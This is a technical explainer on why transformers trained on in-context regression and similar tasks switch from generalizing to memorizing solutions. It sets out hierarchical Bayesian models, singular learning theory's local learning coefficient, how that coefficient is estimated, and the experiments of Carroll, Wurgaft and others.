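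The formula's sigmoid should eventually reach 1, but with a constant learning rate the relative distance sometimes leveled off below that. Gradually lowering the learning rate helped in some runs but not in others. A more serious mismatch appeared in three classification maps with 16-dimensional items. At low task diversity, the two predictors had similar losses and their code compressed to about the same size, so the formula favored neither strongly, yet the transformers were very close to the memorizing predictor. Wurgaft and colleagues multiplied the generalizing predictor's code size by five in these three maps, which gave a good fit overall, though the formula still gave memorizing too little weight at some low values of D.

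### An earlier method with a weight for every condition

The idea of describing a network as an average of known predictors came from *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* (2024), three of whose authors also worked on the Bayesian model. Park, Lubana and colleagues trained transformers on sequences from Markov chains, random processes in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current one. The training pools contained between 4 and 2,048 chains, most with ten states.

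The networks were compared with four algorithms. Two are retrieval algorithms, which match the context against the training chains and average the chains that fit. The other two are inference algorithms, which infer the probabilities from the context alone. One algorithm in each pair counts single states, and the other counts transitions between states. The two that count transitions are the memorizing predictor (retrieval) and the generalizing predictor (inference) for this task.

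Their method, linear interpolation of algorithms, finds the weighted average of the four algorithms that best matches a network's predictions. The weights cannot be negative and must add up to one. With 64 training chains, inference with single states had the largest weight at first, followed by inference with transitions. After about 1,000 steps, weight began to shift slowly toward retrieval with transitions, the usual pattern of transient generalization.

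Park and colleagues fitted these weights only on sequences from the training chains, then used them to predict the networks' performance on new chains. The predictions reproduced both the improvement on new chains and the later decline. As a control, they added four arbitrary predictors to the mixture, including one that always outputs the same state, and the fit gave these almost no weight. The fit's remaining error was small everywhere but largest near the boundaries between phases, so the average describes a network slightly less well while it is switching.

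Fitting separate weights for every combination of training time and task diversity describes how the weights change but does not explain why. It would take more than 900 fitted numbers for many of the maps that Wurgaft and colleagues describe with three. Such a fit also cannot predict behavior in a condition it was not fitted to. The Bayesian model gives a reason for the weights to change and a formula that links them across conditions.

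Park and colleagues also tested the older method on new chains, whereas Wurgaft and colleagues modeled only the networks' behavior on sequences from the training tasks. On new chains, the networks did slightly better than the fitted average predicted. Park and colleagues suggest that a network may rely more on retrieval when a sequence comes from a chain it was trained on.

The formula fixes the weights of the memorizing predictor (M) and the generalizing predictor (G) after training, but a fully Bayesian learner would keep updating them as it read the context. Suppose training has left a weight of 98.5% on M, or odds of about 66 to 1 in its favor. If a new sequence is 1,000 times as probable under G as under M, Bayes' rule changes the odds to about 15 to 1 in favor of G. A model with fixed weights omits this update, which should matter most for sequences from new tasks.

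### Gaps in the derivation

The constant γ contains L_Q, the loss of a particular predictor, but the two predictors have different losses. If each predictor had its own effective sample count, multiplying that count by the predictor's loss would give the network's total excess loss, which is the same for both. The loss gap would then cancel out of η, leaving only the complexity penalty. The derivation works only because it uses one sample count for both predictors. It also treats γ as constant across a whole map, although the predictors' losses on the training distribution vary with D.

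The exponent α also plays an odd role. A larger α means that the network's loss falls faster in the scaling law, but that evidence accumulates more slowly in the effective sample count, so the formula assigns less evidence to a faster learner. A possible justification is that an example teaches less when little is left to learn, though this differs from the poor use of examples that the effective count should represent. The derivation is best read as motivation for a plausible formula, which has to be supported by how well it fits.

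The formula also fails at the start of training. When n is zero, η equals minus the penalty, so the formula predicts that an untrained network will already behave much like the generalizing predictor wherever the memorizing one is more complex. Real networks begin with random outputs, and in regression they may pass through a stage where they always predict the mean. Wurgaft and colleagues therefore apply the model only after what they call the two-hypotheses threshold.

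To find this threshold, they mix M and G using the relative distance as the weight and measure how far the network is from the mixture. This error starts high and drops quickly. They place the threshold where the gap between the error and its minimum has shrunk to 20% of the error's full range for urns and classification, and to 10% for regression. They chose these percentages by judgment, and the threshold can be found only by looking at the trained network.

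The model therefore only partly explains why a network learns the less accurate solution at all. It explains why a network that the two predictors can already describe should favor the simpler one, but not how long the network takes to reach that state or why it takes that long. Adding a third, still simpler strategy, such as predicting the mean, might extend the model to earlier training, but the experiments did not test this.

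### How much of this is explanation?

Wurgaft and colleagues justify their approach as a rational analysis, a method from cognitive science introduced by the psychologist John Anderson. It requires the researcher to specify a learner's goal, environment and computational limits. For a neural network, the goal is the training objective, the environment is the training data, and the limits are the biases of the architecture and the training method. In this model, the limits are a preference for simple solutions and an inefficient use of examples. Earlier research on neural networks supports both, so neither was invented for this model.

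On this view, whether in-context learning is Bayesian depends on the assumptions. Raventós and colleagues had called ridge regression non-Bayesian because it is not the best predictor for the training tasks. Wurgaft and colleagues reply that a learner with a strong enough preference for simplicity can still be right to use it. They do not explain how gradient descent produces the trade-off, and they take the model's accurate predictions as support for the abstraction.

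Psychologists have argued about this kind of explanation for years. In *Bayesian Fundamentalism or Enlightenment?* (2011), Jones and Love observed that much Bayesian research tries to explain behavior from rational principles alone, without reference to psychological or neural processes. Bayesian researchers including Oaksford and Tenenbaum replied that their field does study algorithms and compare competing models. According to *The Bayesian boom*, Bowers and Davis argued that a modeler who can adjust the prior and the likelihood can make almost any behavior look optimal. *How to grow a self* quotes a common reply that a general framework cannot be refuted but a specific model can, unless its defenders protect it with ad hoc adjustments.

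By that standard, the model of Wurgaft and colleagues is a real hypothesis. They calculate the loss gap from the two predictors and the program lengths from compressed files, so the three parameters cannot produce every possible map. The formula implies that more tasks should delay memorizing whenever they shrink the loss gap and raise the penalty, provided the three parameters are positive and α is below 1. The networks could have behaved differently. The fivefold change in code size, however, is an ad hoc adjustment of the kind the critics have in mind, because its only justification is that the original measure gave the wrong answer.

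Much of the explanation also depends on the fitted parameters. Wurgaft and colleagues refit them for each map, so the model does not predict in advance how a change in architecture will affect the switch. For example, wider networks memorize more readily, and the model accommodates this with a smaller fitted β. They also estimated α from the outputs they wanted to explain, and an independent estimate would be more convincing. The derivation defines α as the exponent of the network's loss curve, so one could measure it there and check whether it also predicts the strategy switch.

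A close fit is also weak evidence about what happens inside the network. *The myth of the Bayesian brain* argues similarly that a Bayesian model can describe behavior well even if the brain performs no Bayesian computation. Turnbull and Simon raise the related objection that their own theory derives transient generalization without fitting curves to training runs.

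## How does singular learning theory weigh loss against complexity?

Singular learning theory, developed by Sumio Watanabe, measures a solution's complexity by how precisely its weights must be set. A solution is simple if many nearby settings do almost as well. This leads to a complexity penalty of λ log n for n examples, where λ is the learning coefficient. When λ describes the region around one particular solution, it is called the local learning coefficient (LLC).

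### Why counting weights fails

BIC's penalty of ½ log n per weight assumes that the loss is shaped like a bowl near its minimum, so a small move in any direction raises it in proportion to the square of the distance. Statisticians call a model regular if different parameter values always give different predictions and the loss curves upward in every direction from its minimum, and singular otherwise.

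Even a network with two weights can be singular. Suppose it computes y = abx, where a and b are the weights, and the correct function is y = x. Every pair of weights with ab = 1 computes this function exactly, including a = 1, b = 1 and a = 2, b = 0.5. The loss is constant along this curve and rises only when the weights move off it, so the data constrain the weights in only one direction instead of two.

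Larger networks have many weights that can change without affecting the output, and *From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) lists several ways this happens. A ReLU neuron outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise, so doubling its incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones leaves the network's output the same. If a neuron's outgoing weights are all zero, its incoming weights can take any value. If two neurons have the same incoming weights, only the sum of their outgoing weights matters.

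The bowl approximation fails in these cases because its formula for a solution's posterior weight contains the logarithm of the determinant of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. A single flat direction makes the determinant zero and its logarithm minus infinity. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Local Learning Coefficient* that earlier work comparing flat and sharp minima in neural networks relied on this formula.

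### Complexity as shrinking volume

Let L(w) be the average loss of the weights w on the data distribution, and let w* be a local minimum. V(ε) is the volume of the nearby weights whose loss is within ε of L(w*). Watanabe showed that as the tolerance ε goes to zero,

$$V(\varepsilon) \approx c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}\,(-\log\varepsilon)^{m-1}$$

where c is a positive constant, λ is a positive rational number and m is a whole number called the multiplicity. For a bowl in d dimensions, λ = d/2 and m = 1. A larger λ means that the volume shrinks faster. When m = 1, halving a small tolerance divides the volume by 2^λ, so as Lau and colleagues explain, λ is the number of extra bits needed to locate the smaller region.

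For example, the loss w² is at most ε when w lies between −√ε and √ε. That interval has length 2ε^(1/2), so λ = 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, the interval has length 2ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4. The minimum of w⁴ is flatter, and more of the weights around it are nearly optimal.

The loss w₁²w₂² takes more work. It arises, up to a constant factor, when the network y = w₁w₂x should always output zero. The minimum is the whole cross formed by the two axes. Suppose both weights lie between −1 and 1. In the quadrant where both are positive, the loss is at most ε when w₁w₂ ≤ √ε. If w₁ is below √ε, any value of w₂ will do, and otherwise w₂ can be at most √ε/w₁. Adding up the four quadrants gives

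$$V(\varepsilon) = 4\left(\sqrt{\varepsilon} + \int_{\sqrt{\varepsilon}}^{1}\frac{\sqrt{\varepsilon}}{w_1}\,dw_1\right) = 4\sqrt{\varepsilon} + 2\sqrt{\varepsilon}\,(-\log\varepsilon)$$

The last term dominates for small ε, so λ = 1/2 and m = 2. The table compares these losses with an ordinary two-dimensional bowl when every weight is between −1 and 1.

| Loss | λ | m | Share of weight space with loss below 0.0001 |
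|---|---|---|---|
| w² | 1/2 | 1 | 1% |
| w⁴ | 1/4 | 1 | 10% |
| w₁² + w₂² | 1 | 1 | 0.008% |
| w₁²w₂² | 1/2 | 2 | 5.6% |

The general method is to change coordinates until the loss is a product of even powers, a step called resolution of singularities. If the loss contains the factor u_j^(2k_j) and the change of coordinates multiplies volumes by u_j^(h_j), then

$$\lambda = \min_j \frac{h_j+1}{2k_j}$$

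and m is the number of coordinates that attain the minimum. The loss w₁²w₂² is already a product, and both of its coordinates give 1/2. For the bowl, the substitution w₁ = u, w₂ = uv turns the loss into u²(1 + v²) and multiplies areas by |u|, which gives (1 + 1)/2 = 1. Such coordinates always exist for an analytic loss (one that equals its Taylor series near every point), but finding them for a realistic network is usually impractical.

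A smooth change of coordinates for the weights changes c but not λ. Many older measures of flatness depend on the coordinates, so rescaling the weights of a ReLU network can make the same function look flat or sharp.

λ still depends on the architecture, however. Lau and colleagues construct a model with one weight w between 0 and 1 that outputs w⁸f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸)f₂(x), where f₁ is the identity function and f₂ is a random lookup table. The lookup table has λ = 1/16 and the identity has λ = 1/2, so this model treats the random table as the simpler of the two. They consider the example contrived and suspect that realistic networks behave better.

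### From volume to free energy

The posterior weight of a region U of weight space is the integral of the likelihood times the prior over that region. The free energy is minus its logarithm:

$$F_n(U) = -\log\int_U e^{-nL_n(w)}\,\varphi(w)\,dw$$

Here L_n(w) is the average log loss on the n examples and φ is the prior density. A region with lower free energy is more probable.

To see where the penalty comes from, replace L_n by L and treat the prior as constant near w*. The factor e^(−nL(w*)) then comes out of the integral. What remains depends on a setting of the weights only through its excess loss ε, so we can group the weights by ε. For m = 1,

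$$\int e^{-n\varepsilon}\,dV(\varepsilon) = c\lambda\int_0^\infty e^{-n\varepsilon}\,\varepsilon^{\lambda-1}\,d\varepsilon = c\,\Gamma(\lambda+1)\,n^{-\lambda}$$

where the gamma function Γ extends the factorial to fractions. In effect, only weights with an excess loss below about 1/n contribute, and their volume is proportional to n^(−λ). If m is larger, the integral gains a factor of about (log n)^(m−1). Taking minus the logarithm gives

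$$F_n(U) = nL_n(w^*) + \lambda\log n - (m-1)\log\log n + O_p(1)$$

The term O_p(1) is a random remainder that does not grow with n. The short derivation ignored the random difference between L_n and L, but Watanabe's theorem shows that, under suitable conditions, this difference contributes only to the remainder.

The same coefficient determines how fast a Bayesian learner improves. For a model that can represent the true distribution, Levine gives the expected excess loss on a new example as λ/n after n examples. With λ = 7, that is 0.01 nats after 700 examples. Adding up λ/n over the examples gives λ log n, so the complexity penalty is the excess loss accumulated during learning, as in the *Dorian Gray* experiment.

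### When the posterior changes regions

Suppose that region A contains a simple solution and region B a complex one with lower loss. The difference between their free energies is the log odds:

$$\log\frac{P(B\mid\text{data})}{P(A\mid\text{data})} \approx n\,\Delta L - \Delta\lambda\,\log n + \Delta m\,\log\log n + C$$

ΔL is again the loss gap, and Δλ and Δm are B's values minus A's. The constant C includes the prior, the constants c from the two volume formulas, and the number of regions each strategy occupies. A strategy can occupy several regions, for example because swapping two hidden neurons gives a copy of the same solution.

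If only the first two terms matter, B overtakes A when

$$\frac{n}{\log n} > \frac{\Delta\lambda}{\Delta L}$$

Chen and colleagues call this shift a Bayesian phase transition. The general principle behind it is called internal model selection, because the regions compete like separate models even though they belong to one network.

The toy network in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, whose posterior moved from pentagons to hexagons, shows where a difference in λ can come from. The pentagon ignores the sixth input, so that input's two weights and bias can vary without affecting the loss. The hexagon fixes all three, and each adds 1/2, raising λ from 7 to 8.5. The paper also describes a variant of the pentagon with a positive bias for the sixth input. Its λ is also 8.5, but its loss is 0.0618, compared with 0.0482 for the hexagon. If the constant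 terms are ignored, the variant can never be the most probable solution, because the hexagon is equally complex and fits better.

### Estimating λ in a trained network

Researchers usually have to estimate λ by sampling. The estimator of Lau and colleagues measures how much the loss rises on average when the weights move around near the solution:

$$\hat\lambda(w^*) = n\beta\left(\mathbb{E}_\beta[L_n(w)] - L_n(w^*)\right), \qquad \beta = \frac{1}{\log n}$$

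The average is over a flattened posterior, in which the log likelihood is multiplied by β and an extra term keeps the weights near w*. The volume formula explains why this works. If the probability of a setting with excess loss ε is proportional to e^(−nβε) and m = 1, then the average excess is

$$\frac{\int_0^\infty \varepsilon\,e^{-n\beta\varepsilon}\,\varepsilon^{\lambda-1}\,d\varepsilon}{\int_0^\infty e^{-n\beta\varepsilon}\,\varepsilon^{\lambda-1}\,d\varepsilon} = \frac{\lambda}{n\beta}$$

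and multiplying by nβ recovers λ. With a million examples, nβ is about 72,400, so a solution with λ = 100 should show an average rise of only 0.0014 nats per example.

The samples come from stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which resembles ordinary training with added noise. Starting from w*, each step changes the weights by

$$\Delta w = \frac{\eta}{2}\Big(-n\beta\,\nabla L_{\text{batch}}(w) + \gamma\,(w^*-w)\Big) + \text{noise of variance } \eta$$

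The gradient term lowers the loss on a small batch of examples, the γ term pulls the weights back toward w*, and the noise spreads them out. The loss rises at first, but after many steps it fluctuates around a steady level. The experimenter discards the earlier steps and averages the loss over the rest.

The result depends on several settings, and Lau and colleagues consider the step size η the most important.

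| Setting | If it is too small | If it is too large |
|---|---|---|
| Step size η | The weights do not spread far enough, and the estimate is too low | Sampling becomes unstable, and the estimate is too high or fails |
| Pull γ | The weights may drift to a region of lower loss, giving a negative estimate | The pull drowns out the shape of the loss |
| Number of steps | The loss is still rising, and the estimate is too low | Computing time is wasted |

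Estimating λ can take considerable computation. For transformers trained on in-context regression, *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) used 10 sampling runs of 5,000 steps for each estimate. Tracking λ through one training run took up to 72 hours of processor time. The batch size had a negligible effect.

### How accurate are the estimates?

Deep linear networks offer a test of learning coefficient estimates because mathematicians have worked out the exact values for these networks. A deep linear network multiplies its input by several matrices in a row, so it can only compute a linear function. But many different sets of matrices have the same product, which makes the loss surface highly degenerate. Lau and colleagues found that estimates closely matched the theoretical values in networks with up to 100 million weights.

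Hitchcock and Hoogland noticed that the theoretical value in this test was the smallest λ among all perfect solutions, whereas the estimate came from a randomly chosen one, whose λ could be higher. They therefore generated solutions whose individual λ values were known and compared SGLD with four related samplers. Every sampler was accurate on average at some step size, but many SGLD runs diverged at the step sizes where its average was close to the true value. Two samplers that adapt the step size to each weight worked over a wider range of step sizes and more often ranked pairs of solutions correctly.

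The remaining errors depended on the type of solution. SGLD underestimated λ at the most degenerate solutions but was accurate at more typical ones. The two adaptive samplers overestimated λ at the typical solutions, for reasons that Hitchcock and Hoogland could not explain. This is a problem for studies of strategy switching, which compare solutions that may differ in degeneracy, because errors cancel in Δλ only if they are equal for both solutions.

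The estimator would have some error even with perfect sampling. For the loss w₁²w₂² on the square used above, the average excess loss can be calculated directly, and with a million examples the estimator gives about 0.42 instead of 0.5. The error comes from the logarithm that appears when m = 2, and it shrinks only as 1/log n.

Deep linear networks are also an incomplete test, because their λ always equals half the number of directions that lead away from the set of perfect solutions. In general, λ can be lower than this but not higher. The loss w⁴, for example, has one such direction, but its λ is 1/4 instead of 1/2 because it is flatter near its minimum than a quadratic loss. This extra flatness never occurs in deep linear networks.

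There is no proof that SGLD sampling works in deep linear networks. Existing proofs assume a limit on how fast the gradient grows far from the solution, and these networks exceed it. Hitchcock and Hoogland consider it an open theoretical problem why SGLD still gives good results there. In a small language model, where the true λ is unknown, they also found that SGLD could return plausible but inaccurate values without any obvious warning.

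Comparisons of estimated λ between similar networks are easier to trust than the absolute values. Lau and colleagues trained an image classifier, ResNet18, with different learning rates, batch sizes and momentum, keeping the sampler settings fixed within each comparison. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all went with a lower estimated λ and higher test accuracy. Most of the networks reached a training loss of zero, so training loss alone could not distinguish them.

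### Exact values and bounds

Recent work has extended the theoretical results to some nonlinear networks. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (Kurumadani, 2026) derives an upper bound on λ for networks with one hidden layer and expresses it as a shopping problem. In the simplest case, the network has one input and one output, and the correct output is always zero. The buyer has one coin per hidden neuron. Each term in the Taylor series of the activation function is for sale once, at a price equal to its order, and the buyer starts with the cheapest. The bound on 2λ is the number of terms bought, including any fraction of a term bought with the last coins.

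The Taylor series of the activation function tanh has terms of order 1, 3, 5 and so on. A network with 100 hidden neurons has enough for the first ten terms, because their orders, the odd numbers from 1 to 19, add up to 100. The upper bound on λ is therefore 5, whereas half the number of weights is 100. Kurumadani's bound matches the exact values from earlier work for networks with one input, but it can be too high for networks with more inputs.

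*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for λ in networks whose hidden neurons square their input. Doubling a neuron's incoming weights and dividing its outgoing weights by four leaves the output unchanged, so each neuron has one redundant direction. For a typical solution, λ is half the number of weights after subtracting one per hidden neuron. A network with 14 inputs, 10 hidden neurons and 7 outputs has 210 weights and a λ of 100. With 100 hidden neurons it has 2,100 weights, but λ is only 367.5, because the network can already represent every function of this type and more neurons don't expand that set.

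Cullen and colleagues believe theirs is the first exact formula for a network with nonlinear activations, but Kurumadani cites earlier ones by Miki Aoyagi, including one for ReLU. The results show that λ can be close to half the weight count or far below it, depending on how much of the network a solution needs. These results do not cover transformers, so most experiments on strategy switching have to rely on estimates.

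### What the formula assumes and leaves out

The free-energy formula describes a Bayesian posterior, and whether gradient descent behaves similarly is a separate question. The formula also requires an analytic loss, which networks with ReLU neurons do not always have. A further condition, relatively finite variance, requires all the best solutions in a region to make the same predictions. It also limits how much a nearby setting's excess log loss over the best one can vary across examples, relative to its average. The condition holds if the network can represent the true distribution exactly. For real data, Lau and colleagues say it is unclear how reasonable the assumption is.

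How large n must be before the posterior narrows at the rate given by the true λ depends on the loss surface. For example, if the loss is w⁴ + 0.01w², the square term dominates very close to the minimum, so λ is 1/2. But the fourth-power term dominates wherever the loss is above 0.0002. With a few hundred examples, the posterior still extends into that outer range and narrows roughly as if λ were 1/4. It narrows at the true rate only when n is well above 5,000. Similarly, an estimate of λ depends on the loss tolerance set by nβ.

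The neglected terms can also matter. At a million examples, log n is 13.8 and log log n is 2.6, so a difference of one in multiplicity has about a fifth of the effect of a difference of one in λ. The constant C can have a much larger effect. If the complex solution is ten times as narrow as the simple one in each of 1,000 directions, its penalty increases by 1,000 × log 10, or about 2,300 nats, with no change in λ. At a million examples, λ would have to differ by 167 to have the same effect. In a network with millions of weights, C could therefore determine when the switch happens.

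A more basic difficulty is that λ is defined only at a local minimum, and a network that later abandons a solution may never have been at one. If the loss decreases in some direction from w*, the set of nearby weights with loss below L(w*) + ε does not shrink to nothing as ε goes to zero, and λ is undefined. Levine lists finding a suitable replacement at such points as an open problem. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers in practice treat the neighborhood of any point on the training path as its own Bayesian model, with a prior centered on that point. The estimator then still returns a number, but Watanabe's theorem no longer guarantees that it is the coefficient of log n.

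## Does the free-energy account explain why transformers abandon ridge regression?

The free-energy account fits how transformers' behavior changes with task diversity, D. But the evidence for it is indirect, and the formula predicts the switch far too early if every training sequence counts fully as evidence. In the main test, Carroll and colleagues trained transformers on in-context linear regression and estimated λ for the finished networks.

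They credit Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal (2023) with first observing the switch, which *In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism* called "forgetting". Panwar and colleagues used the regression setting of Raventós and colleagues and trained one transformer for each power of two from 2 to 2²⁰ tasks. With 8 tasks or fewer, the networks never learned to handle new tasks. With 16 to 64 tasks, the loss on new tasks fell and then rose, but it always stayed above the loss on training tasks. With 128 to 2,048 tasks, the networks matched ridge regression at their best but ended training between ridge regression and dMMSE. With more than 2,048 tasks, they reached ridge regression and stayed there.

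Forgetting occurred at every learning rate and network size tested. It was stronger when the task vectors were longer, and with 256 or more tasks the larger networks forgot more. Panwar and colleagues speculated that a smooth normal distribution is simpler for a network to learn than a long list of tasks, but that a very short list is even simpler. Carroll and colleagues replaced this informal notion of simplicity with λ, which they could estimate.

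### Following the networks during training

Carroll and colleagues trained two-layer transformers with 2.65 million weights. The tasks had 8 dimensions, each sequence contained 16 examples, and the noise variance was 0.125. Each run lasted 150,000 steps of 1,024 sequences, or about 154 million sequences. D took 23 values from 1 to 32,768 (2¹⁵), and one more network received a fresh task for every sequence.

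All the networks started from the same weights, and each task pool contained every task from the smaller pools. The first task was therefore in every pool, so the researchers could compare all the networks on sequences from it.

They made this comparison with joint trajectory principal component analysis. They gave each saved snapshot of a network the same 512 sequences and recorded its 16 predictions for each sequence. The resulting 8,192 numbers are the coordinates of a point, and a training run traces a path from point to point. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which a set of points varies most. The researchers applied it to the snapshots from all runs together, plotted the paths along the two leading directions, and then added the points for ridge regression and dMMSE.

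The first direction mostly reflected how far the loss on the shared task had fallen. The second separated ridge regression from dMMSE, although the analysis used no information about either predictor. The choice between these two strategies was therefore one of the main differences among the networks.

| Task diversity D | Course of training | Step with the lowest loss on new tasks |
|---|---|---|
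| 1 to 4 | Straight to dMMSE | 0 to 40 |
| 6 and 8 | To dMMSE, with a partial dip in the loss on new tasks | 1,360 and 1,860 |
| 16 to 128 | Toward ridge regression, then to dMMSE | 2,570 to 14,700 |
| 182 and 256 | Toward ridge regression, then partway to dMMSE | 24,900 and 29,700 |
| 362 to 32,768 | To ridge regression, with no departure | 28,300 to 150,000 |

The temporary shift toward ridge regression became more pronounced as D grew. It appeared mainly in the third, fourth and fifth predictions of each sequence, when the network had seen only two to four examples. So few examples are often enough to recognize one of a few stored tasks but not to determine eight unknown numbers, so the two strategies give very different answers.

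The plots call for some caution because the two directions capture only 27.5% of the total variation, and the paths looked quite different with only snapshots spaced evenly through training. PCA can also produce curves with turning points from a random walk. Carroll and colleagues trust the detour because it coincides with the dip in the loss on new tasks, which they measured separately. PCA adds evidence that the networks also moved toward ridge regression on a task they were trained on.

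The boundary of 362 tasks is specific to these networks. The corresponding threshold was about 2,900 tasks in the small transformers of Raventós and colleagues.

### The prediction

Carroll and colleagues expected ridge regression's extra loss, ΔL, to shrink and dMMSE's extra complexity, Δλ, to grow as D increased. The free-energy formula then gives three cases:

- **Few tasks:** dMMSE has a much lower loss and also a lower λ. Training should go straight to it.
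- **An intermediate number of tasks:** dMMSE has a lower loss but a higher λ. Training should approach ridge regression first and turn toward dMMSE later, after a wait that grows with D.
- **Many tasks:** dMMSE has only a slightly lower loss and a much higher λ. The switch should come so late that training ends first.

These cases match the observed paths, but the match is weak support because earlier work had already reported the pattern the account was meant to explain. A better test is whether the loss and λ change with D in this way.

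### Measuring the two gaps

Carroll and colleagues calculated the losses of the ideal predictors and found that, as expected, the gap between them shrank as D grew. This had to happen eventually, since the two predictors converge. The networks' losses at the end of training are more informative, because the formula applies to the networks and not to the ideal predictors. These losses were close to that of dMMSE when D was low and to that of ridge regression when D was high.

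The complexity gap was harder to measure because λ depends on the architecture, so an ideal predictor has no λ of its own. The researchers therefore used fully trained networks as stand-ins. They took the λ of dMMSE at each low value of D from networks that ended at dMMSE, and the λ of ridge regression from networks trained on many tasks.

The λ of the memorizing networks rose with D and overtook that of ridge regression at about the diversity where the detours began. This is the best evidence for the account, because the experiment's design did not guarantee that the values would cross there. Three smaller architectures gave similar results.

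Above 32 tasks, however, the λ of the memorizing networks stopped rising. Carroll and colleagues found this surprising and suggested that the networks may not have fully approximated dMMSE. The plateau also makes it harder to explain why networks trained on more tasks took longer to start abandoning ridge regression. The loss on new tasks reached its minimum at step 3,180 with 32 tasks and at step 14,700 with 128. If λ really was flat over this range, the longer delay must have come from the shrinking loss gap or from terms that the simplified formula omits.

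The plateau could also be a measurement error. λ estimates depend on the setting nβ, which determines how far the sampler strays from the solution. Carroll and colleagues used 30, the theoretical value for only about 150 examples, because it gave stable estimates across runs. At this setting, each unit of λ corresponds to a rise of 0.033 in squared error, about a quarter of the noise variance. The sampler therefore explored weights clearly worse than the solution and could have missed fine details that matter only close to it.

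Sampling also appeared unfinished for the final networks with low D, which represent dMMSE. If the sampled loss was still rising, their true λ is higher than the estimate, and the crossing with ridge regression is at a lower D. The remaining drift was small (below 2%) in 22 of the 25 snapshots that the researchers checked.

### Different networks, different loss surfaces

The formula compares two solutions available to the same network, but the experiment never measured both in one network. To explain a switch with 64 tasks, for example, one would need the λ of ridge regression on the loss surface that those 64 tasks create. The available estimate comes from networks trained on many more tasks, which create a different loss surface. With 64 tasks, the weights that implement ridge regression may not be at a local minimum, in which case their λ is undefined.

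Networks trained on many tasks never reached dMMSE, so there was no fully memorizing network whose complexity could be measured. The claim that dMMSE is much more complex in this range is therefore an extrapolation, and the plateau above 32 tasks gives some reason to doubt it.

The measurements also don't show whether complexity causes the switch. A network that stores more tasks might well have a higher λ regardless of why it started storing them. A stronger experiment would change the complexity gap while keeping the loss gap fixed, then check whether the switch moved. Turnbull and Simon group this account with explanations that rely on competing circuits inside the network, whereas their kernel methods do not rely on such circuits.

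Carroll and colleagues assume that the formula's remaining terms cancel between the two solutions. They acknowledge that any difference in these terms would affect the odds, especially when n is small. The main results also come from a single random seed.

### The formula puts the switch too early

Carroll and colleagues predicted the order of events and how it should vary with D, but not the step at which a network would switch. Wurgaft and colleagues modeled the timing, but only by fitting how much evidence each training step provides. A rough calculation shows why an adjustment like this is necessary.

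With 32 tasks, two or three examples usually identify the right task, whereas ridge regression needs about eight. Ridge regression's extra squared error adds up to more than 20 over the 16 predictions in a sequence, which at a noise variance of 0.125 is a loss gap of more than 80 nats. λ cannot exceed half the number of weights, so Δλ is at most about 1.3 million. Even with this maximum, the two-term formula gives a switch after about 200,000 sequences, or 200 training steps, but the real network was still improving on new tasks until step 3,180.

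The omitted terms are unlikely to account for the difference. By step 3,180 the network had processed about 3.3 million sequences, so the total penalty would have to exceed 260 million nats, or about 140 bits per weight. A weight normally takes up only 32 bits of memory. The network must therefore have learned much less from each sequence than an ideal Bayesian learner would. Carroll and colleagues claim only that training follows some unknown principle that resembles Bayesian selection, in which loss and λ matter most.

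Step counts are also an uneven measure of training time in these runs, because the learning rate rose steadily over the first 50,000 steps. Every network that later moved away from ridge regression reached its lowest loss on new tasks during that period. The learning rate at that lowest point was nearly 12 times higher in the run with 256 tasks than in the run with 16. Comparing step counts therefore understates how much more the weights could have moved before the later switches.

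### Complexity during training

In an appendix, Carroll and colleagues consider another reading, in which the solutions that guide training differ from the ones the networks end up with. A network might first be drawn to an early, rough version of ridge regression and only later settle into a different solution. There is no obvious way to isolate such an intermediate solution and measure its λ, so the researchers instead estimated λ at snapshots throughout each run, as Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) had done in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*.

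Hoogland and colleagues had studied a smaller regression transformer that received a new task for every sequence, so it had no fixed pool of tasks to memorize. For the first 1,000 steps, it learned to predict zero whatever the context. Between steps 1,000 and 40,000, it learned to use the context. From then to step 320,000, λ fell sharply while the predictions on typical sequences kept improving. During this period, many weights in the network's normalization layers shrank to zero, which left the output insensitive to many other weights. Hoogland and colleagues call this a collapse and suspect it explains part of the fall in λ, though they say existing theories do not account for such simplification.

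Most of Carroll and colleagues' networks followed a similar curve, with λ falling toward the end. At some of the lower intermediate values of D, λ also spiked around when the loss on new tasks was lowest. The account predicts this if a network moves from a simple version of ridge regression to a more complex version of dMMSE. It is also the only evidence that complexity changes within a single network as it switches.

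At higher intermediate values of D, the spike was weaker or absent. λ stayed above its level in the network with unlimited tasks, but there was no clear sign of a move to a more complex solution. The lowest loss on new tasks came near or during the general fall in λ, which may have hidden a spike. The estimates therefore support the account for some values of D and are inconclusive for others.

The general collapse in λ also complicates the comparison between finished networks, because the λ of ridge regression was estimated at the end of training, after the collapse. A network trained on 32 tasks moved away from ridge regression long before then, possibly from a version with a higher λ. The complexity gap at the time of the switch could therefore have been smaller than the gap between the final estimates.

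The networks may not compute ridge regression in the first place. During the collapse, Hoogland and colleagues' transformer became worse at sequences with unusually large inputs, which real ridge regression handles easily. *Transformers Don't In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression* disputes that transformers implement this kind of algorithm at all. Carroll and colleagues matched their networks to the two predictors mainly on sequences like those in training, and they accept that the match may fail on other sequences. They suggest that future work could find a way to prevent the collapse and then track λ again.

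## How long does the simple solution last, and can it last forever?

Unlike the free-energy account, the hierarchical model of Wurgaft and colleagues predicts the step at which a network will switch. Its log posterior odds, η, start out negative and rise as training adds evidence, and the switch comes when they reach zero. Solving η = 0 for n gives

$$n^* = \left[\frac{\Delta K^{\beta}}{\gamma\,\Delta L}\right]^{\frac{1}{1-\alpha}}$$

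where ΔK^β is the complexity penalty in nats, ΔL is the loss gap, γ converts training steps into evidence, and α sets how heavily the formula discounts later steps. At n*, the two predictors have equal weight, so the relative distance should be 0.5.

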